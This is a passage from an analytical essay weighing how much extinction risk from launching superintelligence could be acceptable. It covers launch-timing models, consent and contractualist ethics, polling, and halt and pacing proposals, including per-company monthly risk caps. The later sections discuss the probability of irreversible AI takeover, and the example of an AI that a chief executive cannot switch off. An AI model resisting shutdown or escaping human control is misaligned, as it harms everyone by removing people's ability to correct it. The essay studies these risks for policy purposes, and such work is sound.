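The two views differ in what they count as losing the benefits of advanced AI. Someone alive now would lose them permanently by dying of cancer before the launch, just as they would through extinction, so m includes individual mortality. From the impersonal view, the future can still go well if that person dies, so m includes only the much smaller hazard of extinction. The following figures are illustrative, not forecasts, and assume that p starts at 50% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year.

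| What could be lost while waiting | Yearly hazard | Highest acceptable launch risk | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing person's life | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| The survival of one threatened country | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity, with an assumed extinction hazard | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Humanity, from natural causes only | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 107 years |

Counting future generations therefore lowers the limit from 20% to about 1% and extends the wait by 30 years. At the present rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 1.9 billion people would die in that time, and an earlier successful launch might have saved many of them. Someone who takes the impersonal view accepts these deaths to reduce the risk of losing all future generations by 19 percentage points.

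However, the limit never reaches zero. If the yearly risk of extinction stays above some fixed level, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so Binder concluded that humanity should launch it at some point, however dangerous it is. If superintelligence were the only way to secure a long future, even a very high risk could be acceptable compared with never launching. The limits are low because humanity can wait for a safer launch.

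The row for a threatened country is based on Binder's point about selfish actors. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole, so it should be willing to launch advanced AI at a higher risk of extinction. The same would apply to a government that expects a reckless rival to launch AI first.

Binder worried that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making a system safe enough for a selfish government to launch but still too dangerous for humanity. His model doesn't support this if the risk would have kept falling anyway. A government that accepts a risk of up to 9% would eventually have launched at 9%, so a technique that cuts the risk to 8% only makes it launch earlier and more safely. The technique would be harmful if someone more cautious would otherwise have launched first.

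### How fast safety improves

Nobody knows r, the rate at which launch risk falls, and it affects the limit as much as the choice of whose lives to count. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) evaluates proposals for slowing AI with the same comparison between safety gains and continued exposure. In its main scenario, fitted to one forecasting group's judgements, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard every 2.9 months. If launch risk fell at that pace, r would be about 290% a year.

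| Yearly rate of safety progress | Limit and wait, 2.5% hazard | Limit and wait, 0.1% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71%, no wait | 9%, 170 years |
| 10% | 20%, 9 years | 1%, 39 years |
| 50% | 5%, 4.7 years | 0.2%, 11 years |
| 290% | 0.9%, 1.4 years | 0.03%, 2.5 years |

Moral disagreement about the value of future generations matters most if safety research is slow. If research progresses at 1% a year, people who give future generations the least weight would launch immediately, while those who give them the most would wait for 170 years. At the fastest rate, the two groups would want to launch only about a year apart.

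The rule also assumes that r stays constant. In the 10% case, the risk reaches 5% after 23 years. If safety research stopped making progress at that point, waiting longer would not lower the risk, and even someone who put humanity's long future first should launch. The 1% limit is right only for someone who expects progress to continue until the risk reaches 1%.

### The background risk of extinction

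The assumed hazard of 0.1% a year matches a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern that researchers often cite. It is also close to what Ord's estimates imply. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that he put the risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves roughly 7% over the century from everything else, or slightly under 0.1% a year.

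Natural dangers contribute almost nothing to the background risk of extinction. Researchers have used the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species to estimate that the natural risk is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Most of the background risk therefore comes from human technology, including weapons and pathogens that nobody has built yet. A pause on AI alone would leave people exposed to those, whereas a general slowdown might postpone some of them.

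### Whether faster growth makes humanity safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that a general slowdown would usually be a mistake even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival. In their first model, the yearly hazard depends on the state of technology. A civilisation with nuclear weapons but poor ways of preventing war is in a dangerous state, and the total risk depends on how long it stays there. If the hazard in that state is 0.1% a year and the state lasts 100 years, the probability of extinction is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast and the state lasts 50 years, the probability is 4.9%.

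In this model, if later technology eventually makes the hazard fall fast enough, acceleration improves the odds of survival by bringing safety sooner. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain in the long run with or without acceleration. Stopping all progress is eventually fatal in either case, because even a small hazard kills everyone if it lasts forever. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for about 700 years.

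Their second model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. As in Jones's models, people put more weight on staying alive as they grow richer, so they spend more on safety. The hazard may therefore rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Whether it falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely depends on the same curvature that Jones's results depend on. It does if the curvature is above 1, but at 1 or below, extinction is certain even under the best policy.

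In their example, with a curvature of 1.5, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If AI provided this jump but carried a one-off risk of extinction, it would improve the chance of long-term survival only if that risk were below 1.1%, almost the same as the limit from Binder's rule. If AI instead removed all the remaining risk at once, launching it would give better odds of survival than having no AI as long as the one-off risk were below 35%, though waiting for a safer launch could still be better.

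The argument is weaker when the danger lies in developing a technology rather than living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and a dangerous launch of superintelligence is a clear example. Suppose progress doubles in speed, so the dangerous period lasts half as long. If the yearly risk also doubles, the total risk is unchanged. If the yearly risk quadruples, the total risk doubles. A good policy response can make acceleration safer even then, but if transition risk were the only risk, stopping completely would be safest.

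Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that acceleration affects all technology equally. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the acceleration reduces humanity's chance of survival to zero. People who want to slow AI similarly fear that its capabilities will advance faster than the research needed to control them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not oppose regulating risky technology, and in their second model growth reduces risk largely because it leads to stricter safety policy.

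Critics doubt that policy would respond so well. In comments on a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. His objection applies directly to a race to build superintelligence, since the model has one planner and no rivals. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* added that if AI makes the peak in risk very high, rushing towards it from today's lower risk may be a mistake. The commenter preferred putting more resources into safety while growth continues as before.

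Even so, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* argues that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but a much weaker one for launching a particular system with, say, a 10% chance of killing everyone.

### If the future is dangerous anyway

Thorstad argues that people who fear extinction most have the least reason to expect an enormous future. Suppose every century of human life has the same value v and the same probability R of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is then

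v × (1 − R)/R.

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% every century, the future is worth 999 centuries of civilisation. At 20% it is worth only four, because humanity would probably not last much longer. In that case, reducing this century's risk from 20% to 19% would be worth five years of civilisation, instead of Bostrom's ten million years.

Assuming that later centuries will be better raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the second century from now is worth twice as much as the present one, the third three times as much and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. In Thorstad's simple model, where every century has equal value, even a project that cut a 20% risk by 90% in every future century would be worth only 45 centuries.

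Reducing the risk today could still be worth a great deal if the danger is temporary and the later risk is extremely low. Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period a "time of perils", which a civilisation survives if it learns to control its new powers. If the risk after this century is 0.1% per century, a one-percentage-point reduction today adds ten centuries to humanity's expected future. To add ten million years, the later risk must be about 1 in 10 million per century. Thorstad sees little evidence for such a fall, and suggests in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that the arguments for it that do not rely on AI are too weak.

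Aligned superintelligence might make humanity that safe, and Binder's model assumes that it would. If it did not, humanity would gain much less from a successful launch, but this would not raise the acceptable risk. A background risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year. With safety progress of 10% a year, the launch rule gives a limit of 2.2% if superintelligence removes the background risk. If it leaves that risk unchanged but makes life twice as good, the limit is about 1.1%. If it changes neither the background risk nor the quality of life, there is no reason to accept any risk.

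Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. But it does little to justify a risky launch, because even four centuries is ten times the 40 years that Bostrom assumes people alive today have left.

He may also be too pessimistic. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who gave equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01% would expect humanity to last 5,500 years, five and a half times as long as someone who was sure of 0.1%. By the same logic, a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years adds ten million years to the average. Many people reasonably distrust averages that depend almost entirely on one unlikely scenario, but these do show that the expected future can be long even if the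 risk is high in most scenarios.

### Whether it is good to create future people

All these calculations count the absence of future people as a loss, although nobody would be alive to suffer it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for the view that creating happy people does not make the world better. If they are right, extinction is still terrible for those it kills, but most of Bostrom's ten million years disappears, and the limit rises towards the one that counts only existing people.

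Suppose a couple can have a child now who will have a painful illness, or wait and have a different child who will be healthy. Waiting seems better, but the view has trouble explaining why, because waiting does not benefit the sick child, who would never exist. The explanation seems to require comparing the lives of people whose existence depends on the choice. But the example shows only that if someone is going to exist, it is better that the person be happy, not that ten happy people are better than none.

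Others think a longer future might be bad. Thorstad mentions David Benatar in connection with the fear that our descendants might suffer. If they would suffer enough, preserving the future would be no reason to lower the limit. Thorstad also notes that wiser and more numerous posthuman beings might replace us. Someone who valued their lives as much as human ones might find human extinction less catastrophic for the long future, although an AI that killed everyone might create nothing of value.

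Someone can also care about the future without wanting humanity to fill galaxies. Extinction would end every culture and language, and leave unfinished many projects that people hope others will carry on. Someone could therefore give humanity's survival the same weight as the long lives that superintelligence might give existing people, without counting every possible person. Suppose the yearly hazard is 2.5% for those long lives and 0.1% for humanity's survival, and the risk that launching superintelligence causes extinction starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year. They should then wait about 16 years and launch at a risk just under 10%.

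## Whether anyone may take the risk on everyone's behalf

The surgeon in Bostrom's comparison operates on a patient who has agreed to the operation. A company that launches superintelligence would be risking everyone's lives, and it has asked almost no one for consent. A decision-maker can use a limit of 1% or 20% to judge whether a gamble is worth taking, but not whether they may take it for other people.

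Suppose a company can launch an AI that has a 5% chance of killing everyone and otherwise makes everyone's life twice as good. The expected number of deaths is 415 million. The break-even rule would permit the launch, since it allows a risk of up to 50%. Several philosophers deny that meeting this rule is enough to justify the launch.

### Good odds on average

People usually defend maximising expected value by pointing to the long run. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, chance evens out, and compulsory belts will save about 100 people a year. Chance can't even out over an event that happens only once. Hansson thinks no policy of maximising expected value, however widely applied, could average out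 a nuclear war, and the same must be true of extinction. Other arguments for expected value rest on consistency between choices, but the long-run argument, which is the most familiar, does not apply to the 5% launch.

Expected value also leaves out who bears the risk. In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send a repairman, who would fix the leak but have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one person.

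The 5% launch singles nobody out, so the complaint about being singled out has less force against it. It still faces the objection that the company makes the choice and everyone else's lives depend on it. Hansson, citing Judith Jarvis Thomson, writes that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, so risks do not simply exist. He thinks it matters morally whether someone who hopes to earn a fortune risks his own life or somebody else's.

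### Rights, and why they can't forbid driving

If killing someone violates their rights, exposing them to a chance of death might too. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small that chance could be and still violate their rights. If any chance does, nobody may drive a car through a town where other people live. Hansson concludes that such a strict right would make society impossible.

Nozick thought that the tradition of rights he was discussing could not limit a right against being put at risk to risks above some level. That tradition holds that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, and a theory that sets no minimum size for a harm has no principled way to set a minimum probability. Hansson accepts this objection, though he grants that a small chance of a great harm need not be treated like a small harm.

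The vague boundary is a problem for the theory, but it hardly affects the 5% launch. Hansson reports that most proposals set a negligible risk of death at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. The launch would expose every person on Earth to a risk 500 times as high as 1 in 10,000, and any right against being put at risk would cover that. The boundary matters more to a company that thinks it adds only 1 in 100,000 to the total risk.

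A right can also give way to other considerations. Hansson has proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that it can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. This explains why driving is permissible. I endanger you when I drive and you endanger me, and we are both better off than if nobody could drive. (A pedestrian who never drives still gets ambulances and deliveries.)

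The 5% launch passes part of this test, because it improves each person's prospects. It does less well on fairness. Drivers accept the same risks from others that they impose, but a farmer imposes no comparable risk on an AI company. A fair system would also have to give other companies the same permission, and after 14 launches at 5% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Häggström (2025) makes the same point about Aaronson's 2% in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. If the 2% applied to each new model, extinction would be probable after a few dozen releases. Allowing only one launch would require a reason to give permission to this company and no other.

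*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts instead from human rights law. It treats the right to life as the core right from which others derive, and bases its analysis of AI as an existential threat on that right. The right gives states a reason to prevent a launch with a 5% chance of causing human extinction, but patients whom AI could save might appeal to it too. A 2021 UNESCO recommendation encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect the right to life.

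### Asking for consent

Häggström compares Sam Altman to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people. Häggström concludes that Altman has an even greater duty to show restraint than the driver.

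The comparison to a driver who risks four lives to save five minutes fairly shows the need for permission, but it understates the possible benefits of AI. If one passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital lay across the bridge, some families would tell the driver to jump. Bostrom thinks humanity is in roughly that position. The driver would still need the passengers' permission, and those who were not bleeding might refuse.

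Requiring everyone's consent to a risk would stop far more than AI. Hansson points out that you could veto my driving and I could veto your coal fire, because its smoke harms my health, leaving us in a "society of stalemates". Häggström agrees that the medical rule of informed consent does not suit projects that affect whole societies. Some writers on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, likewise note that such projects are impossible if everyone has a veto, and that otherwise some people bear the risk without having agreed to it.

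He would accept democratic consent instead, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That is more workable, but American voters can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya, and no voters can consent on behalf of children. A majority that votes for the 5% launch still imposes it on the minority, and voting for delay imposes a harm too, since some people would die of diseases that the AI might have cured. Voting can't produce unanimous agreement, but it would take the choice away from people who stand to profit from it.

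Some philosophers ask instead what everyone would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps, because people who disagree about how to handle risk would reach different agreements. Someone who judges options by their worst outcome would reject the 5% launch, while someone who judges them by their average outcome would accept it.

### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether an action is justifiable to each person separately. They do not add up small complaints to outweigh a large one, so they would not let one person die to prevent any number of headaches. They disagree about how to apply this to risk.

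Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for judging an action by each person's prospects beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes one of Frick's cases. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die. If full health scores 10 points, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child can expect 8 points from the first vaccine and an average of 9.99 from the second. A doctor who cared about only one of the children would choose the second vaccine, whichever child it was.

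Someone who judges a choice by the losses people end up suffering would pick the vaccine that paralyses a leg. Under the alternative, some child will almost certainly die, and that child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

Frick's argument supports the 5% launch only if launching gives every person better prospects than every alternative, so that the company could tell everyone that it did what was best for them. Launching is better than keeping things as they are, because each person exchanges a life worth 1 for a 95% chance of a life worth 2, an expected value of 1.9. But the company could also wait. If two more years of safety work would cut the risk to 2%, most people would do better to wait, while someone with six months to live would not.

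That patient creates a deeper problem. Without the launch she will almost certainly die, and with it she has a 95% chance of living. A healthy person who expected no benefit would face only a 5% chance of death from the launch. If contractualists compare these complaints one at a time, without adding up the billions of 5% risks, hers is the strongest, and one dying patient could justify endangering the whole world. Few contractualists would welcome this, and they could resist it by giving more weight to a complaint about being killed than to one about not being saved.

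Judging a risk by the losses it causes gives an unclear answer. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being injured by a falling aircraft part, so about ten will be hurt. Because at least one injury is practically certain, the injured person's complaint counts in full, and air travel seems wrong.

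Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if each of n people has roughly a 1 in n chance of suffering it. He also defines it as a harm with a probability close to one that at least one person will suffer it. The two tests give the same result for aircraft parts but conflict for extinction. A 5% risk per person is far above 1 in 8.3 billion, so extinction is foreseeable under the first test. It is not foreseeable under the second, because the AI kills either everyone or nobody, and the chance that anyone dies is therefore also only 5%. Endörfer says that even those who judge by losses might then discount it.

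A theory is mistaken if it forbids flying because of ten injuries but might allow a 5% risk of extinction. Its supporters would do better to adopt the first test and count the deaths in full, though people who will die without the AI would have an equally strong complaint. Neither version of contractualism explains why extinction would be worse than the same number of deaths in a disaster that humanity survived, because contractualists exclude impersonal reasons such as the loss of humanity's future.

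Rüger objects to judging by prospects because the verdict can depend on ignorance. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive but be disfigured by splinters, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, then under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's life has an expected value of about 9.6 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.5 if he shoots at the others, so under the same theory you should let one of them die. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

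His objection has some bearing on AI. A particular system's design may already determine whether it would kill everyone, just as physics determined whether the Trinity test could burn the atmosphere. The 5% would then describe the company's ignorance. Frick allows people to act despite such ignorance when finding out more would be unreasonably expensive. A company that skipped an affordable safety test could not use this defence, even if the odds seemed good for everyone.

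### Compensation

Endörfer attributes to Rahul Kumar the view that air travel might be permissible if airlines took proper care and compensated the people they injured. He applies this view to Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to a falling aircraft part. Endörfer argues that people who judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand can't explain why Jeb should get full compensation. Their reasoning supports only a payment discounted by his one-in-a-million risk, which would be nearly worthless to him.

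Full compensation for extinction is impossible, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A company could only pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At the $10 million that US agencies use for the value of a life, a 5% risk would cost $500,000 per person, or about $170 trillion for the US population alone, nearly six times the country's annual GDP. Even that is probably too low, because the $10 million is based on much smaller risks. Supporters of the launch could reply that a life twice as good is the compensation, which may be true for the people who receive it.

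### Who gains and who bears the risk

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but the benefits of advanced AI could be very unequal. Even if everyone received an equal share, some people would gain more from it than others. Jones observes that people with low incomes, in poor countries or in the United States, would be more willing to gamble with their lives for a higher standard of living. His formula for the value of a year of life gives a rough idea of how much more willing they would be. The table shows the highest yearly extinction hazard at which people would start using an AI that made their consumption grow by 10% a year.

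| Consumption, compared with the average American's | Limit with log utility | Limit at a curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.5% a year | 0.8% a year |
| The same | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Half | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| A quarter | 2.2% | 13.3% |

The last figure shows that the model fits the poorest people badly. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes a quarter of the American average would value a year of life at less than a year of their own consumption. Below a seventh of the average, or about $5,700 a year, the formula implies that life is worse than death. Many people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living. Jones's observation is sensible as a tendency, but it does not follow that the poor would accept a 13% risk every year.

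It also assumes that their incomes would grow as fast as everyone else's. A person's limit is proportional to the growth they receive. At a curvature of 2, if a worker earning half the average got 1% growth a year instead of 10%, her limit would fall from 4% to 0.4%, well below the limit for an average American who got the full 10%.

How much risk a person should accept also depends on their age and health. In Bostrom's first timing model, with the risk falling by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should launch once the risk is below 48%, but someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the younger populations of poor countries don't give them more reason to wait, because the poor tend to have worse lives and, on average, fewer years left than people in rich countries.

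Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory", but he sets these questions aside. The omission is significant because his argument appeals to the interests of the worst off, and the poor and the sick have a reason to hurry only if the benefits reach them.

How likely people must be to benefit for the risk to be worth taking depends on how large the benefit is. In the 5% launch, a person with no chance of sharing in the gains loses 5% of her expected life. If she had a 5.3% chance of a life twice as good, she would break even. People who doubt that AI will help them might therefore still favour the launch, but those who know they will be left out should oppose it. This will trouble anyone who agrees with Rüger, because the owners of AI may already have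 decided who will benefit, and the people they excluded would support the launch only because they didn't know.

*AI and the falling sky* points to a conflict of interest when technology leaders also lead the public debate on ethics, and argues that attention to extinction distracts from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. But the two concerns overlap, since fair sharing is part of what would make any extinction risk acceptable. *Democratising Risk* criticises the dominant approach to existential risk for relying on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist values that most people don't share, and for fitting the interests of elites who contribute to the danger. The criticism applies to both low and high limits on acceptable risk, since most people probably don't share Bostrom's concern for 10²³ possible lives or his willingness to gamble for lives lasting 1,400 years.

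The bias of the people in charge may not come mainly from money. In Jones's model, at a curvature of 2, the very rich should be more cautious than anyone else, because additional consumption would benefit them little. If AI executives accept more risk than the public would, they may want glory or influence, or believe that a rival would launch anyway. Redistributing profits would do little to change those motives.

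### What polls can show

Public opinion bears on whether a risk is legitimate, but most poll questions about extinction, including those in the YouGov and Politico polls, measure how large people think the risk is rather than how much of it they would accept. Asking people whether to delay superintelligence until it is safe would come closer, because they would be saying what they want done, but it would not produce a numerical limit. Two respondents might both support the delay even though one would call an AI safe at a 1% risk of extinction and the other only at one in a million. Some would also support it because they feared for their jobs.

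Asking people for the highest probability they would accept would be more direct, but answers in percentages are unstable. In June 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated a mean of 26% and a median of 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. It estimated that 13% of people would answer exactly zero, but in its earlier survey, which offered verbal answers instead of percentages, an estimated 66% thought extinction from AI "not at all likely".

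Unless opinion changed between the surveys, at least 16% of Americans would both call extinction "not at all likely" and put its probability at about 15% or more. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not understand well what different probabilities mean, and that the wording and answer options could strongly affect the results. In the same June poll, an estimated 68% worried at most "only a little bit" about AI's effects on their daily lives, which is hard to reconcile with a typical estimate of a 15% chance of extinction.

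Hansson offers an explanation that doesn't assume people are foolish. In everyday life, people round small chances down to zero because they can't keep track of them all, but they stop rounding when the stakes rise. For example, I might check a revolver and say that I know it is empty. If somebody then points it at my head and asks to pull the trigger, I can reasonably refuse and start talking about probabilities. A survey that asks for a percentage may prompt people to stop rounding, while one that offers "not at all likely" as an answer lets them keep doing it.

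The same habit would affect answers to a question about acceptable risk. Asked for the highest chance of extinction they would accept, many people might answer zero, although they accept small risks to everyone whenever a laboratory works with a dangerous virus. Others might choose 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero, without noticing that it is 10,000 times larger than one in a million. A better survey would describe the benefits and who gets them, randomly assign respondents different risks, and ask whether to go ahead, wait or stop. The risk at which half of them would go ahead could guide a government, though the other half would still face a risk they had refused.

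## What risk the halt, pacing and race plans allow

A halt plan would stop development of the most capable AI until the world meets certain conditions. A pacing plan would let development continue more slowly and within limits, and a race plan would aim to build the most capable AI quickly, usually before a rival does. Almost none of these plans state a maximum acceptable probability of extinction. The main exception is a pacing proposal with an example cap of 1% a month for each company, which allows much more risk than it appears to.

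### Halt plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban superintelligence everywhere. They think that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Almost any limit on acceptable risk would rule out building it at that probability. Under the break-even rule, a 95% risk would be worth taking only if success made the future more than twenty times as valuable. They also think that everyone would die whichever country won the race, so every government has a selfish reason to join a ban. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

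The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, has published a draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system and bans some research. Because the two countries do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what they are used for. The halt would last until development could continue without the danger of catastrophe. The draft does not specify what probability of catastrophe would be low enough to end the halt.

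The treaty's drafters admit that it would have drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections might leak secrets. The treaty could also make authoritarian rule easier, although the drafters think the present course is worse in that respect. In other work, the institute compares a halt with three alternatives: a US national project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a world in which countries deter each other by threatening sabotage. It judges the risk of all three unacceptable but does not define an acceptable level.

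The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. Requiring public support partly answers the objection that nobody has asked the public. Requiring scientific consensus could still allow very different levels of risk, because scientists can disagree about how low a risk counts as safe. Their estimates of the risk also vary so widely that consensus is a long way off. The statement does not explain how to make rivals comply.

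### A slowdown agreed with China

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its preferred course in July 2026 as a scenario called Plan A. In the group's *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret. They would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Semafor calls the plan a temporary pause, and in the scenario development stops for a while in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms the best human experts.

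Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carried out Plan A. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with him, describe this risk as "playing Russian roulette with everyone", and it is close to the 17% chance from one bullet in six chambers. He defends the plan on the grounds that every alternative is worse. The 15% is therefore the lowest risk he thinks the world can achieve, and does not show what he would accept if the world could simply decline to build superintelligence. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5% to 20%.

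### The cap of 1% a month

Since an agreement with China may never come, the group also proposed rules that the United States could adopt alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains four options:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers, which would leave none for training better models.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** At least 70%, for example, would go to customers and 25% to safety research whose results companies must publish. Publication discourages cheating, because a company that used this share to make its models more capable would be helping its competitors.
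- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use AI to develop its successors only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, for example.
- **A cap on risk.** Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the government would average their estimates and enforce a maximum. The example is 1% existential risk per company per month.

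The group considers the cap the best option in principle and the hardest to carry out. Under a cap, a company that made its models safer could develop them faster, whereas fixed shares of computing power slow safe and dangerous work alike. But the assessors would need to agree on numbers that nobody can check, and companies would press them for low ones. An outside assessment by the evaluation group METR contains no numerical estimate of risk. It is also hard to say when an AI takeover has become irreversible. A billion deaths would come too late to act on, and earlier signs, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre, are vaguer.

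The 1% comes from a worked example about the period in which AI automates its own development. The period starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that does all of a company's software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task. In the example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The cap reduces this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spreading a 40% risk over three companies and 18 months gives about 1% per company per month.

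The monthly figure sounds much smaller than the total:

| Length of exposure | One company at 1% a month | Three companies at 1% a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

The longer period matters because the cap is supposed to slow development. If the cap added a year, three companies that always ran at 1% a month would exceed the 40% target by a wide margin. To stay within it, they would have to average about 0.6% a month each. The group expects the early months to be safer than the late ones, so it would set the maximum above the average, and the maximum alone would not limit the total to 40%.

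The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour. It bases the threshold on what it thinks the United States could achieve alone. It would lower the threshold if China regulated too and might raise it if China sped up. The group estimates that China is four to eight months behind in raw capability. If American companies stopped, it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American models, and that year would be available for extra safety work.

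### Testing the cap against a limit on delay

Whether a year is enough depends on how quickly safety research works. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out when a government could promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. A company in the model divides its computing power between customers, safety research and more capable AI. Its monthly hazard of catastrophe is

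(h + k × speed) × exp(−S).

Here h is the danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Going slower leaves the number of dangerous steps unchanged and adds months of running a dangerous model. Delay therefore helps only if the company uses it to increase S.

At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months of development, when AI is improving fastest. Without any safety research, running the final AI system would create a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is 57 times the cap set in the model, which is about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. Safety research would have to halve the hazard nearly six times to get below the cap. This would take at least 17 months with all computing power in safety research, and the company has 30 months if development may finish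 at most a year late. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed in the model, no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

Gan's main policy is to learn first. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety. It then develops AI at the speed it would otherwise have followed, exactly a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so work that would have taken half of the total takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. **At that lowest workable productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.** (The 75% uses the full assumed productivity.)

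Most of this improvement comes from the early research. The cap alone would not produce it, because the probability of catastrophe would be about 77% if the monthly risk stayed at the cap for all 30 months. When the company does the research first, the monthly risk reaches the cap only at the last step, so the total risk is far lower. A company can also break the cap and still have a fairly low total risk. If it paused for a year at the start, moved its development computing power into safety and then resumed, the total risk would fall to 15%, but the monthly risk would still exceed the cap at some point.

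To get the 8% result, customers would go without service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. It is hard to see how a company could survive that without outside money, and the plan conflicts with the AI Futures Project's suggestion of reserving 70% of computing power for customers. If safety research is as productive as assumed, customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value under a version with 7.5 months of learning.

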